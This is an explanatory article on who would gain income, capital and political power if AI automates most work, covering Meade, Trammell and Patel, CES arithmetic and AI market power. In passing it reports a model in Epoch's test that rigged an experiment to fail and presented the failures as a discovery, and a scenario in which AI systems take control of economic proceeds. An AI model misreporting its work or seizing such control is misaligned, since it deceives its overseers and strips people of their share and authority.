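# Who gains and who governs when AI does most of the work: rule by a few or an order of many agents

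## Income, ownership and power in an automated economy

Most people in rich countries live mainly on what they earn by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots come to do most of that work, the income it produces will go first to whoever owns the machines, and everyone else will need some other claim on it, such as shares of their own or payments from a government. Some economists and AI researchers expect a small group of owners to end up with most of the wealth and then most of the political power. Others think that many people, firms and states could each keep enough wealth and power to hold the others in check.

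The dispute concerns three things that a society can spread widely or leave in a few hands. Income is what a person receives over a year. Ownership of capital is title to the machines, software, land and buildings that produce things. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, including decisions about who owns what. The three tend to go together, so it is easy to argue about one while meaning another, but a society can spread one widely while a few people hold most of another.

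On an imaginary island of 100 households, machines do all the work and produce 1,000 baskets of goods a year. One household owns every machine, but the law requires it to give 10 baskets to each of the other 99, leaving it with 10 as well. Incomes are equal, while ownership is as unequal as it can be. The other 99 households depend on that law for their food, and only the owner can switch off the machines. If each household instead owns a hundredth of the machines but an unelected council of five writes the laws, income and ownership are both equal, but the council could cancel everyone's shares at any time. In a third case, all 100 households can vote, but one owns the machines and keeps all 1,000 baskets. Power is equal on paper, but what happens next depends on whether the voters redistribute the owner's wealth before the owner uses it to influence them.

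The British economist James Meade, later a Nobel laureate, worried about the equal-income version of this island. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he argued that taxes and subsidies could equalise incomes and still leave power and status very unequal. A person with property can live on capital for a while and so refuse bad terms from an employer or the state, while a person without it has to keep qualifying for an income from one or the other. The inequality economist Branko Milanovic makes the same distinction in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026). He compares giving every citizen shares in the top AI companies, which they could not resell, with nationalising those companies and paying out the profits. Both would distribute the money in roughly the same way, but the state would control the companies under nationalisation, and no outside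 body would under the share scheme.

### Full automation, income shares and rent

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. The cost condition matters because a robot that lays bricks well but costs twice as much as a bricklayer won't replace him. People may still work under full automation, but no employer needs them to. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines "transformative AI" in nearly the same way.

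Capital means everything productive that someone can own, apart from people's own labour, including chips, robots, software, buildings, hammers and farmland. All income in an economy divides into a labour share, which employers pay as wages, and a capital share, which goes to owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in the developed world has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. Unequal ownership affects incomes more when this share is larger. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but that this barely affects overall inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income.

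The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It takes the gap between each person and each other person, averages those gaps, and divides by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is what person $i$ has, and $\bar{x}$ is the average. On the island with a single owner and a generous law, the Gini for income is 0 and the Gini for machines is 0.99. If the law lapsed, the Gini for income would also rise to 0.99.

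Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what is needed to keep an asset or firm in use. Suppose one household owns the island's only spring, would keep it open for 5 baskets a year, and charges 60 because there is no other water. The extra 55 baskets are rent, and competition from a second spring would remove most of them. Not all income from capital is rent, because people won't build robots unless the earnings cover wear and compensate them for waiting. A government could take the 55 baskets and the spring would still work, but if it took everything the robots earned, there might soon be no robots.

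### How far automation has come by late 2026

Tests on real paid work show that AI is still far from full automation. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent. The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did well at coding and data analysis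 and badly at tasks that required judgement. One of them set up an experiment so that 22 per cent of runs could return no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none of them reached the standard for employees either.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much of the company's own research its agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the job, with rates of 79 per cent for watching over training runs and 25 per cent for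 writing the code that runs finished models for users. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, describe abilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

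How automated a job looks depends a good deal on the standard used. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate AI output on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. They project 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, but for work of "minimally sufficient quality", well short of what the freelance clients were paying for. All of these tests cover work that people do at a computer. Growiec and colleagues allow that machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work, in which case manual workers could gain for a while at the expense of office workers. Some substitution is already under way. In a survey for Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said that AI now does work they once handed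 to a coworker or contractor.

### Where the question came from

Meade came to the problem by studying Mauritius, which in the early 1960s had a few rich sugar estates and a fast-growing population of poor workers. Labour was so plentiful that the efficient wage, the one at which everyone would have work, was very low, and at that wage most of the island's income would go to the landowners. Meade saw that automation could have the same effect in a rich country. If machines raised total output while an extra worker added little to it, efficient wages would fall as a share of income even as the country grew richer.

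The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Let $q$ be the labour share, $p$ the fraction of all property income that goes to the richest group, and $l$ the fraction of all wages that goes to the same group. The group's share of total income is then

$$i = p(1-q) + lq$$

Meade estimated that the 5 per cent of Britons with the highest incomes in 1959 received 66 per cent of income from property ($p$) and 17 per cent of income from work ($l$). With a labour share ($q$) of 85 per cent, they received 24 per cent of all income. If the labour share fell to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, they would receive 29 per cent. Meade did not extend the calculation to full automation, where $q = 0$. All income would then come from property, so the people with the highest incomes would be those with the most income from property. By Meade's figures, the 5 per cent of the population with the most property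 income received 92 per cent of it.

Meade called the resulting society the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". A few enormously rich people would own the property, the automated industries would employ a small workforce, and everyone else would compete for jobs as footmen and kitchen maids. He thought this hideous and considered four remedies. Unions or the law could force wages up, but that would reduce employment. The state could tax the rich and subsidise the poor, but that would weaken incentives and leave the ownership of property unchanged. The other two remedies were to spread private property widely or to put it in public hands, and Meade wanted economists to study both.

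The question drew fresh attention when AI began to look capable of office work. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, modelled how automation raises inequality through the incomes of capital owners as well as the wages of the highly skilled. Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* that power would shift further from labour to capital, and proposed an "American Equity Fund" as a remedy. Each year, large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value, owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in dollars, and every adult citizen would receive a portion of both. This is close to the property-owning democracy Meade had in mind. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, still assumed that nearly everyone would have a job. They treated income inequality and the dominance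 of large firms as separate issues, and thought that the worse outcome on each was the easier one to reach.

Since 2025, more of the writing has assumed full automation from the start. Trammell and Patel's essay is the best-known economic statement. Albrecht (2026) soon replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objecting that the essay conflated how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can coordinate. A separate literature covers the politics. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about how humans could lose influence through many small steps in AI development. Legal scholars have since discussed it alongside the idea of an AI oligarchy.

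### The argument for concentration

The argument is mostly about two outcomes. In an oligarchy, a small group owns most of the machines, takes most of the income, and has enough power to stop everyone else from changing that. In a pluralistic equilibrium, many agents hold wealth and power, none can dominate the rest, and each has room to pursue its own goals. Other outcomes are possible, such as a dictatorship that pays everyone the same generous income, or a case Growiec and colleagues mention in which AI systems themselves administer the gains. The case for expecting oligarchy has four premises.

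1. *Full automation sends income to capital.* When machines can do any job as cheaply as a person, more machines no longer need more hands to run them, and the capital share climbs towards 100 per cent. Not everyone finds this obvious. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, calls the destination of the gains a hard economic question that turns on conditions in several markets at once.

2. *Ownership of capital concentrates.* It is already concentrated. Trammell and Patel give American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. So if all income came from capital and all wealth earned the same return, the United States would pass that record without a single asset changing hands. The premise goes further and holds that the largest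 owners will keep pulling ahead. Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, thinks that greater inequality is "likely but not certain", because technologies on this scale might raise capital income below the top as well.

3. *Political power follows.* Owners can pay for campaigns or threaten to move their assets abroad, while people whose work nobody needs can no longer strike. Against this, *How to Count AIs* notes that people will keep the right to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI. The disagreement is over how much those rights are worth once their holders have little else to bargain with.

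4. *The result lasts.* Wars, wasteful heirs and upstart companies have broken up great fortunes before. Trammell and Patel argue that AI could remove such shocks, by making the world more stable or by letting the rich control what happens to their wealth after they die.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about a 41 per cent chance.

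Oligarchy could also arise in other ways, so that figure is not its overall probability. The economist Paul Krugman describes the United States as strongly oligarchic already, before AI has had much effect on wages, and sees the concentration of wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour a tiny elite. A government or company that controlled the most capable AI systems might be able to take power before the labour share fell, and decide who owns what afterwards.

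## What happens to wages when machines can do every job

The case for expecting oligarchy starts from the claim that full automation would send almost all income to the owners of capital. New machines have often raised wages instead. A carpenter gets more done with a power saw than with a handsaw, so employers will pay more for carpenters, and the saw's owner earns nothing from it unless a carpenter uses it. Whether the claim holds depends on how well machines can work without people.

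### Substitutes, complements and a formula

Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can earn a great deal from them. If they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops and everyone else benefits. Capital works like this when it needs workers to run it. As machines multiply, workers become scarce relative to them, and wages rise enough to lower capital's share of income. Economists then call capital and labour gross complements. If machines instead stay useful as they multiply, capital's share rises, and the two are gross substitutes.

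The elasticity of substitution puts a number on this. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20 per cent more machines per worker. The elasticity is then about 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when it is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. Economists often build the elasticity into a formula for output, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

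$$Y = \left(aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $a$ is the weight on capital, and $r$ sets the elasticity, which equals $1/(1-r)$. If firms compete, they pay for each machine what one more machine would add to output, which is $a(Y/K)^{1-r}$. Multiplying by the number of machines and dividing by output gives the capital share:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{aK^r}{aK^r + (1-a)L^r}$$

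As capital accumulates, $K^r$ grows if $r$ is positive, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. If $r$ is negative, $K^r$ shrinks and the share falls towards zero. The wage is $(1-a)(Y/L)^{1-r}$.

In this example, $a$ is one third and capital and labour both start at 1. Output is therefore 1, the capital share is 33 per cent and the wage is 0.67, whatever the elasticity. Capital then rises to 100 while labour stays at 1.

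| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Wage, as a multiple of the old wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 33% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Infinite | 34 | 98% | 1.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners' total income falls from 0.33 to less than 0.01, even though they have a hundred times as many machines. With an elasticity of 2, they take 83 per cent of all income, yet the wage quadruples because the economy is 16 times larger. So a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this for competitive economies in which doubling every input doubles output. For any given amount of capital per worker, one labour share maximises wages, and further automation raises wages as long as the actual share is above that level.

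### When a machine can do the same work

In the table's last row, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, and the wage stays the same however many machines there are, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and lasts three years, which comes to $20,000 a year, and interest, electricity and repairs add another $10,000 a year. If it covers the shifts of three people, nobody can earn more than $10,000 a year in that job, and that limit falls as robots get cheaper.

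That ceiling is in dollars, but robots should also lower the prices of most things people buy. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, argues that in the most straightforward models, real wages rise even after machines can do everything. Unless robots are better than people by the same proportion at every job, people can gain by specialising and trading with them. Italians likewise earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, although the rest of the world earns vastly more in total than Italians do. Trammell also thinks that wages could fall to zero, and expects labour's share of income to fall in either case. Even if full automation makes workers richer than they are today, they could end up with a tiny fraction of total income.

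Wages can also fall before automation is complete, if the range of jobs machines can do grows faster than investors can build machines. In an economy with three tasks, where customers always spend a third of their money on each, output is $3(x_1x_2x_3)^{1/3}$, where each $x$ is the number of machines and workers assigned to that task. If there are two machines for every worker, but the machines can do only one of the tasks, output per worker is 2.38 and the wage is 1.59.

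When machines become able to do another task, half of them move to it, and all the workers move to the one task that is left. Output rises to 3, but the wage falls to 1. If investors then double the number of machines, the wage climbs back to 1.59, and it would keep rising with more machines. If machines become able to do the last task too, the wage drops to 1 again, and this time no amount of investment raises it. The capital share goes from 33 to 67 per cent when machines take over the additional task, stays there while investors add machines, and reaches 80 per cent as soon as automation is complete. Rapid investment can therefore protect wages during the transition, but in this example it does not raise the labour share.

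### Evidence from the past

Trammell and Patel were replying to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) held that capital has replaced labour easily for hundreds of years. They agree with most economists that the two have been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least for the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if capital and labour are complements. The long stability of the capital share is also consistent with this, just as people have always spent roughly the same amount on left shoes as on right shoes because one is no use without the other.

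They also point to what inventors work on. If a firm has 100 workers and 1,000 robots doing the same job, making the robots 1 per cent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better. Yet most innovation has aimed at getting more out of each worker, which suggests that labour has limited production. If machines could already have multiplied without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

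Piketty's evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income dipped at the same time. If capital and labor were complements, that share would have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, and that the pattern may reverse after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods. This one episode in two countries doesn't outweigh the other evidence.

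This is good evidence about looms, lorries and office computers, which needed people to build and run them. It can't settle what would happen with machines that build, run and repair each other, and Trammell and Patel's argument for a switch is much shorter than their argument about the past. They find it hard to deny that someone will eventually automate all work, because doing so would be so valuable, and labour would then no longer limit production. Their argument allows for some human jobs to remain, provided each has a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't rush to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful.

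Ray and Mookherjee (2020), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, reach the same conclusion with a formal model. If robots can make more robots, income per person grows indefinitely and labour's share of income converges to zero. Their model assumes that a person can keep accumulating machines but can supply only one person's labour, and can improve that labour only by learning a better-paid occupation.

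The national labour share may be a poor early warning of such a switch. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share in American business outside farming has recently reached 44 per cent, above the historical range. But the economist Alex Imas, whom Patel interviewed alongside Trammell in 2026, said that statisticians had changed their accounting methods over the same decades, and that some research finds no fall in the labour share under consistent methods. Trammell suggested looking at individual products and adding up the wages along the whole supply chain, including those of the people who made the machines. By that measure, nobody has yet fully automated the making of any product. Even for computers and electronics, the American capital share has stayed at around 50 per cent. A product whose capital share climbed towards 100 per cent would be the first clear sign that machines could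 make something without human labour.

### Why hardware takes the income

The CES formula lumps all capital together. Growiec and colleagues split production into physical action, which machines carry out, and the instructions that direct it, which can come from people or AI software. A van, for example, needs either a human or a software driver. Chips and robots count as physical capital in their model. Machines and instructions are complements, and the scenarios differ in whether AI can replace the people who give the instructions.

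Suppose first that AI remains a tool that people have to direct. Its share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero, because software becomes plentiful while the people who can use it remain scarce. Physical capital and human work eventually divide all income between them, as they did before AI.

If AI can do only some essential tasks alone, output rises much further and the disruption may last longer, but income ends up divided the same way. Workers move into the tasks that AI can't do, where they are scarce and well paid. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards whatever is hard to automate as everything else gets cheaper.

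Under full automation, the share of income going to human work falls to zero and the share going to physical capital rises to 100 per cent. The share going to AI software also falls to zero. A firm with 1,000 vans and software that can drive any number of them can deliver more parcels if it adds a van, but not if it only adds another copy of the software. The copy needed to drive the new van costs almost nothing, so the extra income goes to whoever owns the vans. Software might earn a lot during the transition, while there are still many vehicles and other equipment that AI could take over from people, but eventually hardware becomes scarce.

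This result may not hold, for two reasons. First, it requires instructions to become ever more plentiful relative to machines, but Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which by their own formula would keep the shares constant. Second, they leave out market power, and a company that owned the only good driving software could still charge the van owners for it. Both problems affect only how hardware and software owners split the money, and workers get close to nothing in every version.

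Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems keep the proceeds, either because companies gave them that authority to stay competitive or because the systems took it. For people, this resembles foreign ownership, since the income leaves the human economy. If the AI systems respect human property, people and AI both accumulate machines, but the human share shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people might then fall, because they would all share a small, slow-growing economy. If the AI systems don't respect human property, they decide how much people receive, if anything.

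### Whether the capital share stops short

Albrecht accepts that AI could make machines a much better substitute for workers and push capital's share of income up to 60 or 70 per cent, but he doubts it would reach 100. That would take either perfect substitution, with no task left in which people have a comparative advantage, or capital that grows forever relative to labour. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers what they want for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus whatever the machines lose in value. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent a year, mostly because better hardware comes out, investors need a 33 per cent return on every additional machine, however many already exist.

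In the worked example, capital's share of income depends heavily on how fast machines lose value. With an elasticity of 2, and machines that each take one unit of output to build, the return on an extra machine starts at 33 per cent and falls towards a floor of 11 per cent as machines accumulate. If machines lose 5 per cent of their value a year, investors need a return of only 8 per cent, so they never stop adding machines and the capital share approaches 100 per cent. If machines lose 12 per cent a year, investors stop when there is about 33 times as much capital as at the start, and the capital share settles at 74 per cent. If machines lose 30 per cent a year, investors stop almost immediately, and the capital share hardly changes. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough by itself to send all income to capital.

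Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than these figures suggest, though. A chip loses value when a newer one does more for the same money, and investors will buy the newer one next. If progress alone cuts the price of computing by 30 per cent a year, after ten years a given amount of computing will cost about 3 per cent of what it did, and will have to earn only about 3 per cent as much to satisfy an investor. Ordinary wear, by contrast, doesn't make the replacement cheaper. Albrecht also notes that land could run short and halt accumulation, but the income from scarce land would go to landowners, who own capital in the broad sense used here.

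Even if capital's share of income stopped rising at 74 per cent, income could still be highly concentrated. In Meade's figures for Britain in 1959, the 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of wages. If those fractions held while the labour share fell to 26 per cent, the same people would receive 53 per cent of all income, up from 24 per cent. Albrecht's objection matters a good deal for wages and for the effects of a tax on capital, but the argument for concentration can survive it. Evidence on how fast robots physically wear out, and on whether the return on new AI hardware holds up as companies install more of it, would help show which way things are going.

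### Tasks that stay with people

A stronger objection is that some essential tasks will stay with people. In Growiec and colleagues' partial automation scenario, the labour share holds up no matter how good AI becomes at everything else, as long as production needs some human input that nothing can replace. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* gives several reasons why people might keep such tasks. People on the spot know things that no central system records. Somebody has to take responsibility when things go wrong, and the law can't punish an AI system. Voters and professions can also lobby for rules that keep people in their jobs.

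The more a scarce human skill earns, the more a company stands to gain by building a machine that has it. Trammell and Patel argue that if such a machine is possible at any price, ever-rising wages would eventually make it worth building. This is a serious problem for the argument from local knowledge, because sensors and better software could erode the advantage that knowledge gives people. It matters less for the argument from legal responsibility, where the obstacle isn't technical.

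But a legal requirement may take little labour to meet. If a doctor has to sign off every diagnosis and signing takes ten seconds, a few doctors can serve a city. Labour would stay essential without becoming scarce, and its share of income would hold up only if the economy grew so large that there were too few people to sign things, or if a profession limited its numbers and charged more. Wage data could help test the objection. The bottleneck is real if pay for tasks that AI can't do rises far above other pay and stays there for years while companies try to automate those tasks.

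### Work that people value because a person does it

The most interesting objection grants that machines can do everything and holds that customers will want people anyway. Trammell, who ends up rejecting it, gives it its sharpest form. Suppose that $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods each person has, $L$ is the quantity of human services, and people's satisfaction is

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

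In this example, machine-made goods can give people up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can add at most 1. $L$ is fixed at 1 because only the number of robots grows. The share of their money that people spend on human services rises from 9 per cent when $K$ is 1 to 52 per cent when $K$ is 5 and 99 per cent when $K$ is 10. By then they have so many goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is worth as much as before.

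There is evidence for the tendency. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from an American think tank, observes that bars across the United States still pay bands to play, a century after the player piano. Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021) describes research by the economist Diego Comin and colleagues, who found that people spend a larger share of their money on services such as health and education as they get richer. That research, which Imas builds on in *What will be scarce?*, attributes more than three quarters of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

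Imas expects spending to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is paying for. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as performers. In one of his experiments, making an art print one of a kind raised bids by 44 per cent for human-made work but only 21 per cent for AI-made work, apparently because buyers felt that anything made with AI could be reproduced. He notes that the top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and that the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. He thinks the labour share may well fall but will remain substantial, which is a more modest conclusion than the formula's.

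Trammell's main reply is that new products keep arriving. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend everything on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers because inventors gave them other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Its share could fall without anyone making a better Coke because companies introduced many other drinks. Machines that can do research should be able to invent new products faster than ever.

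He adds that services provided by people will have to compete for customers' time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver, even if the ride is free. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, patented goods or an army larger than a rival's, and the income from those goes to owners. Even if human services kept their share, a few stars might earn most of it, with little benefit to anyone else.

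Both cite research by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share has still fallen as the country has grown richer. I find that awkward for Imas because it is close to a direct test of his view. People do have a taste for human work, but over recent decades technology has more than offset it. Imas answers that artisans lost out to factories because most households were still too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that this could change once basic goods cost next to nothing. He also points out that relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans. But many of them have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet, so we can't infer from that number how many customers would pay for a human nurse if a robot were just as good.

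Imas wants researchers to measure this by asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person at each step. A large premium for nurses and teachers, and not just for artists, would make his case much stronger. But as Patel pointed out to him, researchers can't survey people about products that nobody has invented yet. The best evidence about those may be how spending changes as machines multiply. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, and for most of that time the share of the economy spent on computing fell, because people ran out of valuable uses faster than chips got cheaper. Recently the H100, a widely used AI chip, has cost more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though newer chips are better and there are far more of them. That could be a temporary shortage. If it lasts, it would suggest that people are finding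 new uses for machines faster than companies can build them, which Trammell's side of the argument depends on.

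## Which firms, suppliers and users keep the gains from AI

If most income goes to the owners of capital, it still matters which owners get it. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware owners to get it, but AI developers with market power could take much of it instead. Competition could also turn much of the gain into lower prices, which would help people who own no capital.

### A $100 task that now costs $10

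If a translation agency pays a freelancer $100 to translate a contract, and an AI model can now do the job equally well for $10 of computing and electricity, somebody gains the $90 difference.

If one developer has the only model that can do this, it can charge the agency just under $100 and keep nearly all of the $90. If several developers have equally good models and can rent as many chips as they want, they will undercut each other until the price reaches $10. The agency then saves $90. But if other agencies use the same models, they will undercut each other too, and the $90 goes to their customers. An agency with no close rivals could maintain its prices and keep the saving.

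But chips may be scarce. Suppose customers want 1,000 contracts translated a day and the available chips can handle only 600. The other 400 still go to freelancers at $100 each, so agencies will pay up to $100 for the AI version, and developers will bid for chips until the $90 goes to the chips' owners.

| | Agency pays | Developers keep | Chip owners keep | Agency and its customers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
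| One developer, plentiful chips | $100 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Competing developers, plentiful chips | $10 | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Competing developers, scarce chips | $100 | $0 | $90 | $0 |

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that a fixed stock of chips earns a lasting rent only if customers want more work than the chips can do. If better software let the same chips translate all 1,000 contracts, the price would fall to $10 and the rent would disappear. Similarly, a power company earns only its ordinary price, which is part of the $10, unless power or grid connections run short. A chip maker without serious rivals could take the $90 from the data centres that buy its chips by raising its prices until the data centres earn only an ordinary return.

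*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that developers earn the lasting economic rent in the mature market that investors are betting on. Anyone can rent broadly similar chips, so competition holds down the return on them, while a trained model and a trusted brand are hard to reproduce. The developers' rent would shrink if models became interchangeable.

The $10 covers running the model but not training it. If training adds $5 per contract, developers that charge $10 lose money on every sale. Some will eventually leave the market, and the rest will need to charge at least $15. The situation in the second row of the table therefore can't last unless somebody subsidises training. If only one developer survives, the price could go much higher than $15.

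Developers can also charge more once customers have got used to their models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that gets better at adapting one developer's model as it uses it. If switching would cost the business $20 a contract in lost experience, its current developer can charge nearly $30 while rivals charge $10. The developer is less able to keep the customer if that experience carries over to other models.

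Firms that build products on someone else's model can earn less when computing gets cheaper. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a fall in the price of computing always benefits the model's developer and consumers, but it reduces these firms' profits if computing is expensive to begin with.

### The translator's loss

In the table, translators still charge $100. Suppose AI takes so much of their work that they will translate a contract for $60, which is what they could earn in another job. The agency would hire a translator rather than pay a developer more than $60, so even a monopolist can charge at most $60. At that price the developer keeps $50, the agency and its customers save $40, and the translator is $40 worse off. The translator's loss offsets the $40 saving, so the developer's $50 equals the economy's entire net gain.

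*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies this limit in a model of a whole economy. Displaced workers crowd into other jobs and push down wages there, and a monopoly supplier of AI typically charges as much as it can without driving firms back to human workers. The displaced workers may suffer what the paper calls a "double harm". Their pay falls when AI arrives at a low price. If the supplier later raises its price, but not enough for firms to rehire anyone, those firms' products become more expensive and the workers' lower pay buys less. The model treats AI as an import, so the supplier's profits leave the country and national income can fall even though firms have become more efficient. Athey and Scott Morton think this may also be a fair approximation for a country that has its own AI companies but where their profits don't circulate widely.

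A monopolist that has to charge every customer the same price will also leave some work to people. For example, nine tasks might cost $100, $90, $80 and so on down to $20 when people do them, and $10 each when AI does. If AI suppliers competed, customers would automate all nine, for a total saving of $450. A monopolist earns the most by charging $60 per task and selling five. It makes a $250 profit and its customers save $100. The remaining $100 of possible savings is lost because people go on doing the other four tasks.

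Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find the same slowdown when they add a monopoly to their model, which has three groups of workers. Wages for people who compete with AI, such as customer service staff and routine coders, fall along with the price of AI, even while total output grows. Doctors, teachers and others who use AI but don't build it get raises in line with output. The engineers and researchers who build it do best, because AI companies and other employers bid against each other for them. Under monopoly, workers who compete with AI lose less and those who build it gain less, but the economy also produces less.

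The model describes the transition to full automation better than full automation itself. In the model, workers produce everything, including the AI, so there are no machines to own and competing developers make no profit. If AI could build AI, the engineers would lose their advantage as well.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If $C$ is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms would produce $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, then

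$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

One AI developer seems able to serve the whole market for less than two could, because training a model is expensive and running another copy is cheap. If training costs $10 billion and running the model for every customer costs $40 billion, one developer would spend $50 billion. Two would spend $60 billion between them, since each would have to train its own model.

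Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the fullest economic case for worrying that a few developers will dominate the market, although they describe it at the time as fiercely competitive. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If the cost of keeping up grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They compare this with the early 2000s, when digital platforms lost money for years in the hope of being among the few survivors, which then earned monopoly profits. They also describe how the developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

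Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This kind of speed-up could create a monopoly only if it helped one developer much more than its rivals. If several companies speed up together, customers get better models sooner and still have a choice of supplier.

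Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to be worth much. They also compare the cost of training with the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. If running costs in the example above grew from $40 billion to $400 billion, a second developer's training would add only 2.4 per cent to the total cost. The inequality would still hold, so this argument shows that competition would waste little money, which is weaker than the claim in their title.

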